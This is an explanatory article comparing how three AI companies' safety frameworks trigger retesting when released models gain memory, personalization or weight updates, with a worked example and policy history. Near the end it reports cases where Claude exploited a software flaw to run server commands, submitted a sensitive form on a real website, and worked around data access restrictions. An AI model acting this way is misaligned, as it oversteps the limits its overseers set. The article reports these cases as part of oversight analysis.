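# How the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind safety frameworks treat memory, personalization and updates after release

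## The three frameworks and the ways a released AI system can change

A frontier safety framework is a policy that sets out how an AI company will test its most capable models for severe dangers and what protections it will add if it finds them. These dangers include help with building biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI research that outpaces human supervision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first such policy in September of that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

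Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the makers of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, are among the twelve. Any of them can test a model thoroughly before release and still be serving something different some months later. The company may replace the model with an improved version under the same name, let customers train it further, give it a memory or connect it to new tools. Whether the company must then test again depends on the exact wording of its framework, which differs considerably among the three.

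### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

All three frameworks share the same basic logic. The company describes a level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, and tests whether its models have reached it. If one has, stronger safeguards are due.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when, once connected to the right equipment, it can complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human help. The framework applies only to risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds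 of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model that its framework covers, and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can order "deep dives", such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, or laboratory studies by outside groups. To learn what a determined attacker could get from the model, OpenAI tests a variant that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software around a model, such as tools, prompts and control loops, that lets it do more. Elicitation is the testers' whole effort to bring out the most a model can do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar provision for scaffolding and extra computation. Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" slightly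 below the real thresholds, in case a model crosses a real one between two rounds of testing.

A model at OpenAI's High level needs safeguards before release. OpenAI may train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor how people use it or restrict who gets access. It also tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to a given input. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards while it is still in development.

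OpenAI went through this sequence in 2026 with a model called Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity after internal tests and expert assessments. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it reported stricter isolation and monitoring for Astra and a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

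OpenAI made that finding conditional, saying that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The threshold therefore applies to a model together with its tools and access, which can change after the test. Google DeepMind likewise defines its thresholds for "models or systems", and expects any acceleration of AI research to come more from models built into workflows than from a model alone. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolding and elicitation keep improving.

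### The three documents

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the most recent of the three texts and OpenAI's is the oldest.

| Company | Document | Current version | Areas with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
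| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment |

Anthropic revises its policy often; version 3.4 was the fifth of 2026. OpenAI may also change its framework soon. It promised to "evolve" the framework in its August post on pacing, and wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September that it was working on a framework to codify its newer training practices. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no new version.

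The companies also differ in what they promise to do once a model reaches a threshold. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, recounts that Anthropic's first policy tied each capability level to required protections and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. A rewrite in February 2026 loosened the link between capability levels and protections. Anthropic now separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe. In April 2026, Google DeepMind instead added a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

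Each company wrote its own framework, can amend it and decides how it applies. Anthropic calls its text a "voluntary framework". At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on most risk assessments. At OpenAI, company leaders decide on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function". California law now also requires large developers to publish a framework, but Anthropic and OpenAI address their legal duties in separate documents. When OpenAI (2026) published its separate document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

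### Three kinds of change

Companies often update models after release. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. Updated models can keep their names, as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did after an update that OpenAI covered in an October 2026 safety document. Google DeepMind counts different versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, but it does further testing on new versions.

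In a hypothetical case, a company tests and releases an AI assistant in early January, switches on a memory feature later that month, and updates the weights in March and May. One user, who manages a small firm's computer network, talks to the assistant most days. By July the assistant has six months of notes about her, her network and how she likes to work.

The assistant's answer is a function of two things:

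answer = f(W, x)

W stands for the weights. The input, x, is everything the model receives before it answers, including the company's instructions, the user's question, and any documents or notes. Software around the model assembles x and acts on the answer. After release, a company can change W, the surrounding software, or the stored information that goes into x.

The weights change when somebody trains the model further. In the example, the January weights W₀ give way to W₁ in March and W₂ in May. Each is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one point in training or updating. The developer may have produced them by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, perhaps to make it better at writing code. If the developer offers the service, customers can also fine-tune the model on their own data, so one model becomes many private variants.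 Customer fine-tuning often leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones, called an adapter. That still counts as a change of weights, because a different set of numbers now processes the input. In continual training, the weights keep changing while people use the system, so there may be no obvious point where one version ends and the next begins.

Developers also make copies of a model that are cheaper to run, either by training a smaller model to imitate it (distillation) or by storing its weights at lower numerical precision (quantization). Both methods produce a new set of weights.

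Stored information changes when the system saves something from one session and uses it in a later one, without any change to W. Facts about a user or a project go into persistent memory, and methods go into a skill library. For example, if the assistant gets a script to work after several failures, the software can save the script with a short description and add it to the model's context the next time a similar task comes up.

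The surroundings change when the company gives the same model new tools, such as a web browser, a place to run code or control of the user's email. They also change when the company spends more computation on each answer. Suppose a model solves a problem in one try out of ten. If it makes ten independent tries and there is some way to recognize a correct solution, its chance of success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Real attempts tend to fail in similar ways, so the gain is usually smaller, but it requires no training.

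A single decision can lead to more than one kind of change. When the company in the example switches on memory, it changes the model's surroundings once, on a known date. Notes then build up for months, separately for each user, without any further decision by the company. Customer fine-tuning is similar, in that the company opens a service and its customers then change the weights. OpenAI lists fine-tuning access and significant new features among the changes that can bring an existing model back under its framework.

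### How a memory feature works

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Its weights stay fixed between updates, and its input is gone once the session ends. A memory feature makes up for this with ordinary software outside the model. Designs vary, but a typical one works like this:

1. **Saving.** In February the user mentions that her firm's backup server runs an old operating system and that an upgrade has just failed. The model has instructions to record useful facts, so it produces a one-line note, and the software writes the note to a database under her account. In some designs a separate program goes through finished conversations and writes the notes afterwards.
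2. **Retrieving.** In July she asks why the nightly backup has stopped. The software looks for notes that bear on the question. If there are only a few, it can load them all. If there are hundreds, it has to search.
3. **Inserting.** The software places the chosen notes in the model's input, next to her question. The model processes them as it would any other text.
4. **Answering.** The model runs on the May weights, W₂, as it does for every other user, and may suggest that she check the old operating system first. The software can then save a new note about how the repair went.

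The search in the retrieval step often relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares the question's list q with each note's list n by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · n) / (|q| |n|)

The score is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. The software picks the few notes with the highest scores, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once and irrelevant notes would leave less room for useful ones.

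None of these steps changes the weights. If the user had kept the February note in her own file and pasted it in with her question, the model would have had the same information. If she deletes the note from the database, later answers will no longer draw on it. Removing a fact from the weights is much harder, because training spreads information across a very large number of them. But if the company trains its next checkpoint on saved conversations, some of the information in the database ends up in W.

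The January testers examined f(W₀, x), with no notes in x. In July the network manager gets answers from f(W₂, x + m), where m is what the software retrieves from her six months of notes. Another user has the same W₂ but a different m. The company can test W₂ once for everybody, but it cannot test every user's notes in advance because most of those notes do not exist yet. Whether such notes make a model more capable in any dangerous sense is a separate empirical question.

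Personalization means adapting a system to one user, through either stored information or weights. In the first case, the software keeps a short profile of the network manager's preferences, such as brief answers and commands she can paste, and adds it to the input each time. In the second, the company trains a small adapter on her past conversations, so her answers come from W₂ plus a set of numbers that nobody else has. She might not be able to tell which method the company used. In the example, the company uses only the text profile, so in July she has her own notes but the same weights as everyone else.

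## Reassessment triggers: compute, time, checkpoints, deployments and judgement

A reassessment trigger is a condition that requires a company to test a model again. Whether the company in the example has to run a second round of tests by July depends on its framework's trigger, which could be based on training compute, elapsed time, saved versions of the model, product releases or the judgement of its own staff.

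### Five kinds of trigger

With a compute trigger, the company tests again once the computation that goes into training has grown by a set factor. It can follow that growth while a training run is still under way, and it has little room to argue about the figure afterwards. The drawback is that only training counts. A new tool, a better prompt or six months of notes may make a system more capable without adding anything to the total. (Lawmakers count training computation too, mainly to decide which models and developers a law covers.)

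With a time trigger, the company tests every few months, whether or not anything has changed. These tests can cover memory, tools and fine-tuning if the testers include them. But the company may discover a change months late, and it will sometimes put effort into testing a model that has hardly changed.

A checkpoint trigger ties testing to saved copies of the weights. It suits small updates that use very little compute. Someone still has to choose which checkpoints to test, because a training run can produce many and continual training has no natural last one. If the company in the example had tested W₀, W₁ and W₂, it would have covered every set of weights its users encountered, but none of their notes.

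A deployment trigger applies when the company releases a model or a significant feature. This trigger would have made the company consider memory when the feature launched, but not again as notes accumulated, because accumulating notes involves no further release.

Finally, a company can let a named officer or committee judge whether the model has changed enough to need testing. This judgement can cover any kind of change, including memory, but only if somebody notices the change. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the company considered testing and decided against it or never checked for changes.

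### The first rules

The early frameworks combined several of these triggers, and all three companies set an exact threshold for compute. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to run evaluations before, during and after training, "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. It also planned to test checkpoints periodically during training. It set no interval for testing, although its Preparedness team had to report to company leaders and the board every month.

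The general promise to reassess when capabilities change is somewhat circular, since a company usually has to run tests to find out whether they have changed. The doubling rule gave OpenAI one fixed trigger that did not depend on already knowing this.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), Google DeepMind said it was "aiming to" evaluate its models at every 6-fold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

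Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, also had a three-month interval. Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, set out a two-step procedure. A preliminary assessment of a new or existing model established whether it was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through a comprehensive assessment. A model met that standard if effective compute had risen at least 4-fold or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. It then required a comprehensive assessment, which Anthropic hoped to finish within about a month. Other models needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer chose to order a comprehensive assessment.

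| Company | Text | Rise in effective compute | Interval | End of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 1.0, September 2023 | 4-fold | 3 months | Interval lengthened October 2024 |
| OpenAI | Beta framework, December 2023 | More than 2-fold | None | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Version 1.0, May 2024 | 6-fold | 3 months | February 2025 |
| Anthropic | Versions 2.0 to 2.2, from October 2024 | 4-fold | 6 months | February 2026 |

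A 100-fold increase in effective compute would have triggered six rounds of tests under OpenAI's multiple, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

### Counting effective compute

Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computation, a model trained with that method and the original amount of computation has twice the effective compute. Anthropic's first policy already used "scaling" to cover both more computation and better algorithms.

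Version 2.0 defined a K-fold increase more formally, as an improvement in a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks equal to the improvement from training the baseline model with K times the computation. (A pretrained model has completed the main training run but not the later stages that shape its behavior.) Anthropic planned to track the figure during pretraining on a weighted mix of data, such as coding and science. It called this an open research question and said it might switch to another metric.

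The simplest way to estimate the rise is to multiply. Suppose that training W₁, the March weights, took 1.5 times as much computation as W₀, with algorithms that were twice as efficient:

rise in effective compute = 1.5 × 2 = 3

In a footnote, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the same calculation with different numbers, multiplying a 3-fold increase in compute by a 3-fold gain in efficiency to get a 9-fold "effective scaleup".

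A 3-fold rise would have required new tests under OpenAI's old rule, but not under Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's. Suppose the May weights, W₂, then bring a further 1.4-fold rise. Anthropic measured from the last model that had been through the comprehensive assessment, which in the example is still W₀, so the total rise is 3 × 1.4 = 4.2-fold and the tests are due. Measuring this way meant that a company could not avoid the tests by taking many small steps.

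It could, however, switch on memory without changing the count. Memory changes neither the computation nor the efficiency of the training algorithm, so its factor is 1, and the March total stays at 3 whether the network manager has no notes or six months of them. Measuring performance directly would not have detected the difference either, because Anthropic meant to measure the pretrained model before anyone attached a memory to it.

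### What the count left out

How much a compute rule misses depends on how much a model can improve after its main training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) estimates this for published techniques of five types: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating training data. It gives each technique a "compute-equivalent gain". A technique has a gain of 5 if it raises a model's score as much as training with five times the compute would.

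Most of the techniques were worth more than a 5-fold increase in training compute, and some more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent as much compute as the original training. So a company could add about 1 percent more compute and gain more than it would from the 4-fold increase that Anthropic allowed between comprehensive assessments.

These figures are rough and cover models from 2023 and earlier. They come from published results, not new experiments, and a technique that helps a great deal on one benchmark may do little on another. The gains can't simply be multiplied, since two techniques may fix the same weakness. The survey also gives no figure for the gain from six months of one user's notes. Still, it makes a strong case against relying on training compute alone.

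Anthropic linked to the Davidson paper in version 2.0, and its six-month clause dealt with the problem in a crude but workable way. The clause measured these improvements in calendar time because Anthropic did "not yet have a metric to estimate the impact of these improvements more precisely". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the same sentence seventeen months after the paper.

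### Whether the six-month clause reached memory

The clause covered "finetuning and other capability elicitation methods". In a footnote, Anthropic called this "a broad category, including techniques like improved prompting and agent scaffolding". It did not mention memory, but a memory feature is fairly ordinary scaffolding, so on a natural reading the clause included it.

It is less clear whether the notes themselves count as part of an elicitation method. Engineers or testers develop such methods, whereas the network manager's notes build up through ordinary use, so one could argue that the notes are only data for the scaffolding. The answer hardly affects the timing, because Anthropic used calendar time. A new assessment would have been due in July, six months after the January one, even if everybody had agreed that the notes did not count.

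It is less clear what the testers then had to do. A comprehensive assessment had to allow for the resources of a realistic attacker, "such as scaffolding, finetuning, and expert prompting". Nothing in that list required a memory filled with months of material, so the testers could have met the July deadline by testing W₂ with an empty database.

Google DeepMind's three-month rule referred only to progress in fine-tuning, so it would cover memory only if read loosely. OpenAI promised to catch any non-trivial change, before or after training, which was broad enough to cover both memory and the notes, but it set no date.

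Anthropic also tried to allow in advance for some changes that it would not see. Version 2.0 required a model to be far enough below a threshold that it was unlikely to cross it if, in the months after testing, somebody modified the model through one of Anthropic's own fine-tuning products or stole it. The policy called this margin "headroom". The first policy had fixed the margin at a 6-fold increase in effective compute. Anthropic replaced the number with informal forecasts because the science of evaluation could not support confident predictions about how large the margin should be.

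Google DeepMind also left a margin of this kind. Such a margin could cover memory as well, if a company had some idea of how much difference memory makes.

### From three months to six

Anthropic (2026) admitted in the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes that it had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation and had produced better evaluations. To prevent "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", it extended the interval to six months. In the policy's changelog, it gave the broader reason that a three-month cycle had pushed teams to keep running evaluations when they could have been making them more thorough and improving their methods.

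A three-day delay is trivial and hardly justifies doubling the interval. The same entry contains a better reason, Anthropic's more serious admission that some of the evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. However, a member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team, commenting on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, said that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that it was unlikely to matter. If frequent tests miss much of what a model can do, running them less often but properly may well be an improvement.

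The same discussion showed that the new wording was unclear about timing. Anthropic promised to carry out the preliminary check "routinely", without giving a date, and the check then determined whether six months had passed. According to the post, this did not commit Anthropic to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months, but the Anthropic employee read the policy as making exactly that commitment. Another commenter thought that the old interval had run from the end of one round to the end of the next, which is awkward when nobody knows how long a round will take, and that the new one was supposed to set when testing starts. Everyone seems to have agreed on the intention, but if the interval only determines when testing starts, the results can arrive a month or more after the six months are up.

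How much that matters depends on the speed of progress. METR measures it by a model's time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The growth over an interval of t months is then:

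growth = 2^(t / 3.6)

At the present rate, the horizon grows 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. Adding a month of testing to the six-month interval raises the growth to about 3.8-fold, while a delay of three days adds only about 2 percent. At half the present rate, the horizon would grow as much in six months as it now does in three, so an interval that looked reasonable in a slower period can become long without any change to the text.

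METR's trend compares successive models, each usually with new weights. The 3.2-fold figure therefore estimates how far a company's newest model may be ahead of the one it last tested, if the company retested only on a fixed schedule. It does not measure how much a single released model changes as it gains notes or tools, which could be much less. It therefore cannot show how much memory improved the network manager's assistant between January and July.

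### Why the numbers disappeared

Google DeepMind was the first to drop its numerical triggers, the 6-fold and three-month rules in version 1.0 of its framework. It had aimed to put that version into practice by early 2025. In February 2025, it replaced the rules in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), which said it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", and to evaluate any of them that could indicate "an exceptional increase in capabilities".

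In return, Google DeepMind gained the flexibility to test more often, or to set the warning level lower, if fast progress was using up its safety buffer. It also committed to testing models with suitable scaffolding, so that the results would reflect the systems people were likely to build with them. That is an improvement for changes such as memory, although it doesn't settle when the tests must happen. Two months later, OpenAI replaced its doubling rule with a list of the deployments its framework covers.

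Anthropic kept both of its testing rules until version 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explains the rewrite at length but does not single out these rules, so the reason for the change has to be inferred from the rest of the argument. The old rules set when Anthropic had to check again that a model was far enough below the capability thresholds for the basic ASL-2 safeguards to be adequate. By the time of the rewrite, that check no longer gave clear results.

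Anthropic gave biology as an example. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end. Rules about when to repeat a test are less useful when the results are this inconclusive. Anthropic had already activated the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025 as a precaution.

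Automated research raised a similar difficulty. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold in that area, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. It had by then promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.5. That trigger already depended on judgement, and it led to a written account of risk, whereas the older rules had led to a comparison with a threshold.

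Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) extended that approach to all publicly deployed models, with a Risk Report every three to six months. If every report covers every public model, Anthropic no longer needs a 4-fold rule to choose which ones get a full assessment. The policy still sets a time interval, but it now determines when Anthropic publishes a report.

Some critics had objected to the loss of precision well before this. In the LessWrong discussion of version 2.0, a commenter quoted a critic from SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, who thought vaguer thresholds gave Anthropic more room to put scaling ahead of safety as competition grew. Another participant agreed that the text was vaguer but said the first version had never been very precise.

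A numerical trigger requires a company to test even when nobody there wants to. If the decision is left to staff, they may be reluctant to test because they know what an unwelcome result would lead to. According to GovAI, Anthropic justified version 3.0 of its policy partly by saying that the old version had discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold, since that could mean very costly safeguards or a pause. By loosening those consequences, Anthropic also gave its staff less reason to avoid judging that a model has changed. OpenAI still requires safeguards before it releases a model at its High level, so whoever decides whether to test there has more to lose by ordering a test.

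## Anthropic: periodic reports and the "significantly more capable" model

Section 3.1 of Anthropic's policy (version 3.4) calls for periodic Risk Reports. It also sets two triggers, both based on Anthropic's own judgement, for an "off-cycle" analysis of a single model between reports.

| Document | When it is due | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report | Every three to six months | All publicly deployed models and some internal ones |
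| Off-cycle analysis of a public model | When Anthropic deploys the model | A model it determines to be significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analyzed |
| Off-cycle analysis of an internal model | Within 30 days of the determination | A model it determines could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly beyond those it has publicly analyzed |

### What a Risk Report has to contain

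A Risk Report describes Anthropic's models and actions as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It must include every model that Anthropic has publicly deployed on that date, whether or not the model is considered new, improved or dangerous. If the company in the example followed this policy and W₂ was in service on the coverage date, its report would have to include W₂, however small the May update was.

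The rule for internal models is narrower. Anthropic must include one if it has determined that the model could pose risks related to automated research or misalignment, and that these risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically qualifies.

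Anthropic added the coverage date in July 2026 so that its staff would not have to rush an analysis of very recent changes, but this means the public may wait longer to read about them. Anthropic published its latest report on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, using the full 30 days, and the next one is due by mid-February 2027. The public might not read about a change made on 16 July for almost seven months, unless it called for an off-cycle analysis. Anthropic may include newer information in a report, but it does not promise that it will be complete.

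For each model in the report, Anthropic must present its evidence about what the model can do and how it behaves, including test results. It must also describe the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The policy does not require new tests or set a maximum age for results, so a July report could rely on January tests for any January weights still in service. Anthropic can also analyze similar models together, such as W₁ and W₂, if it justifies the grouping.

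Version 3.4 does not include the old instruction to allow for a realistic attacker's resources, only a general promise to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations.

### Analyses between reports

The off-cycle rule for public models depends on the phrase "significantly more capable", which Anthropic does not define using a compute multiple, test score or list of abilities.

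For new models, the rule may add little, because Anthropic already publishes a system card, a long document of test results, with each release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 appeared on 28 May, two days after version 3.3 took effect. It reports tests for chemical and biological weapons, automated research and misalignment, and concludes that Opus 4.8 does not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Given that conclusion, the off-cycle rule did not apply and the policy did not require Anthropic to publish the finding, but it published its analysis anyway.

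These analyses can record fairly small changes. In a stand-alone report on one model, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

For internal models, the 30 days start from the determination, not from the day employees started using the model. The policy sets no deadline for the determination.

Anthropic changed the off-cycle rules in version 3.3, in May 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared a model with those in the most recent Risk Report. The comparison is now with every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analyzed, including in a system card, so the baseline can change with each release.

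In the example, suppose the company published a Risk Report on W₀ in January and a system card analyzing the risks of W₁ in March. Under the old wording, the company would have compared W₂, released in May, with W₀, a 4.2-fold rise in effective compute. Under the new wording, it compares W₂ with W₁, a 1.4-fold rise. (Anthropic no longer uses such multiples, so these figures only illustrate the size of the steps.) A company could therefore release a long series of modest updates without ever triggering the rule, as long as it published a risk analysis of each one. This is a minor loophole if the analyses are thorough, but the policy sets no minimum standard for them. If the company had published nothing about W₁, the baseline would have stayed at W₀ and both increases would have counted toward the threshold.

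The rule for internal models also became narrower. Anthropic previously had to publish a discussion if an internal model could pose significant new risks under any of its thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons. The current rule covers only misalignment and automated research. The reason may be that far fewer people could misuse an unreleased model, though an employee or a thief still could.

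### Adding memory to a released model

The off-cycle rule applies "when we publicly deploy a model". If Anthropic switched on a memory feature for a model it had released and analyzed months earlier, then on an ordinary reading it would be deploying a feature, not a model. No new analysis would be due, even if the feature made the model much more capable. The policy defines neither "model" nor "deploy", so Anthropic could treat a model with memory as a new deployment, but it is not required to.

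The periodic report requirement more plausibly covers memory. Anthropic words its capability thresholds in terms of "AI systems", and a system would normally include its memory and tools. Each Risk Report must discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds and document any other considerations "material to our risk analysis". If Anthropic's staff knew that memory had made a public system markedly more dangerous, they could hardly leave this out of the next report.

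However, the policy does not specifically require them to find out. It does not instruct them to test a model with memory switched on, let alone with months of realistic notes. Testing W₂ with an empty database would meet the policy's explicit requirements, as it would have under the old six-month clause. The network manager's notes would matter only if someone at the company already suspected that notes like hers made a difference.

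Oddly, the rules for internal models come closer to covering this kind of change. They depend on the risk a model could pose, which can rise when employees give the same weights more access, better tools or a longer memory. The misalignment threshold depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and what sensitive assets it can reach. If Anthropic starts using an existing internal model for large-scale, fully autonomous research, that use alone brings the model into the next Risk Report. The off-cycle rule for public models depends only on capability, so it would not apply if the network manager gave her assistant control of the firm's servers.

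### Changes to safeguards

Anthropic separately promises that once a Risk Report has described its safeguards, it will either keep to that description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. It also says it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. The next report must review the noteworthy changes, including temporary ones, and explain how they affected overall risk.

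This duty covers what Anthropic does to contain a model, not what the model can do. Suppose the example company's January report describes a filter that checks each conversation for dangerous requests. If engineers later exempt saved notes from the filter, the company has changed a safeguard and must report the change if it is noteworthy. But the filter might also stay unchanged and work less well because notes now carry information from one conversation to the next. The company would not have changed its practice, so the problem would come up only under the requirement to discuss how effective the safeguards are, and only if the company had noticed it.

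This kind of reporting can be slow to reveal a lapse. Anthropic has classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. They did not run on a large body of contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic published its first Risk Report during that period, in February 2026, and disclosed the gap in the August report, about four months after it had closed and too late for outsiders to help shorten it.

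### Who decides

Section 3.1 does not name who determines that a model is significantly more capable, referring only to "we". Elsewhere, the policy has the Responsible Scaling Officer make judgement calls on how to interpret and apply it, so unclear cases presumably go to that officer. The chief executive and the officer jointly approve each Risk Report and any deployment or development plans that follow from it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must give their own approval only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

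Anthropic has internal and external checks on these decisions. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer examines whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. The trust can also request an external review of a Risk Report.

These checks work better for a published report than for a question that nobody raised. If no one considered whether a new feature had made a model significantly more capable, a reviewer may find no document to examine. People who work inside the company are more likely to notice the omission. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access resembles an employee's.

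### The August 2026 Risk Report

The second Risk Report, from August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026). The report also revealed an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) described it as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. A rule that applied only to public models would not have covered it.

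Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) often groups models together. Its misalignment chapter concentrates on Mythos 5 and Model 2, with a section of about one page on the other models. (The February report had an appendix that listed every Claude model by release date.) Grouping is a sensible way to save work if a weaker model is never riskier than a stronger one, but that assumption is less safe when the weaker model has a memory, a set of tools or a user base that the stronger one lacks.

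No heading in the report's introduction or misalignment argument mentions memory, personalization or updates to released models. The text under those headings could still cover these topics, but none of the argument's eight main claims is about changes after release. The closest claim is that Anthropic expects little harm from unknown "context-dependent" misalignment, meaning bad behavior that appears only in certain circumstances, which could include having six months of accumulated notes. Anthropic acknowledges that some forms of this misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. It also argues that customers' use of its models is less likely than its own use to lead to a catastrophe from misalignment, which may explain why features for customers receive less attention.

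METR's outside review of the misalignment section was fairly limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic checked the review before publication. These terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's own policy for formal external reviews, which lets reviewers publish what they like as long as they protect confidential information. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future.

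### The debate over version 3

Anthropic wrote version 3 partly because it argues that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, and partly because it now considers its old lists of required controls for future capability levels "overly rigid". It cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough, so it prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should be able to make for the safety of its systems. Anthropic also said when it announced the rewrite that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

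The August report gives some support to the point about transparency. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi, previously skeptical of periodic reports, came to think that skepticism was mistaken. The post says Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a good deal of new information, some of it alarming. Its verdict was moderately positive, assuming Anthropic was not leaving out the worst.

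Anthropic also publishes findings that the policy does not require. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) belongs to a series of stand-alone reports that Anthropic wants to issue more often, in addition to system cards and Risk Reports. It describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around data access restrictions. Anthropic says the real-world effects were minimal. The public could learn from reports like this about problems with a released model's memory well before the next Risk Report, but Anthropic chooses their timing and subjects.

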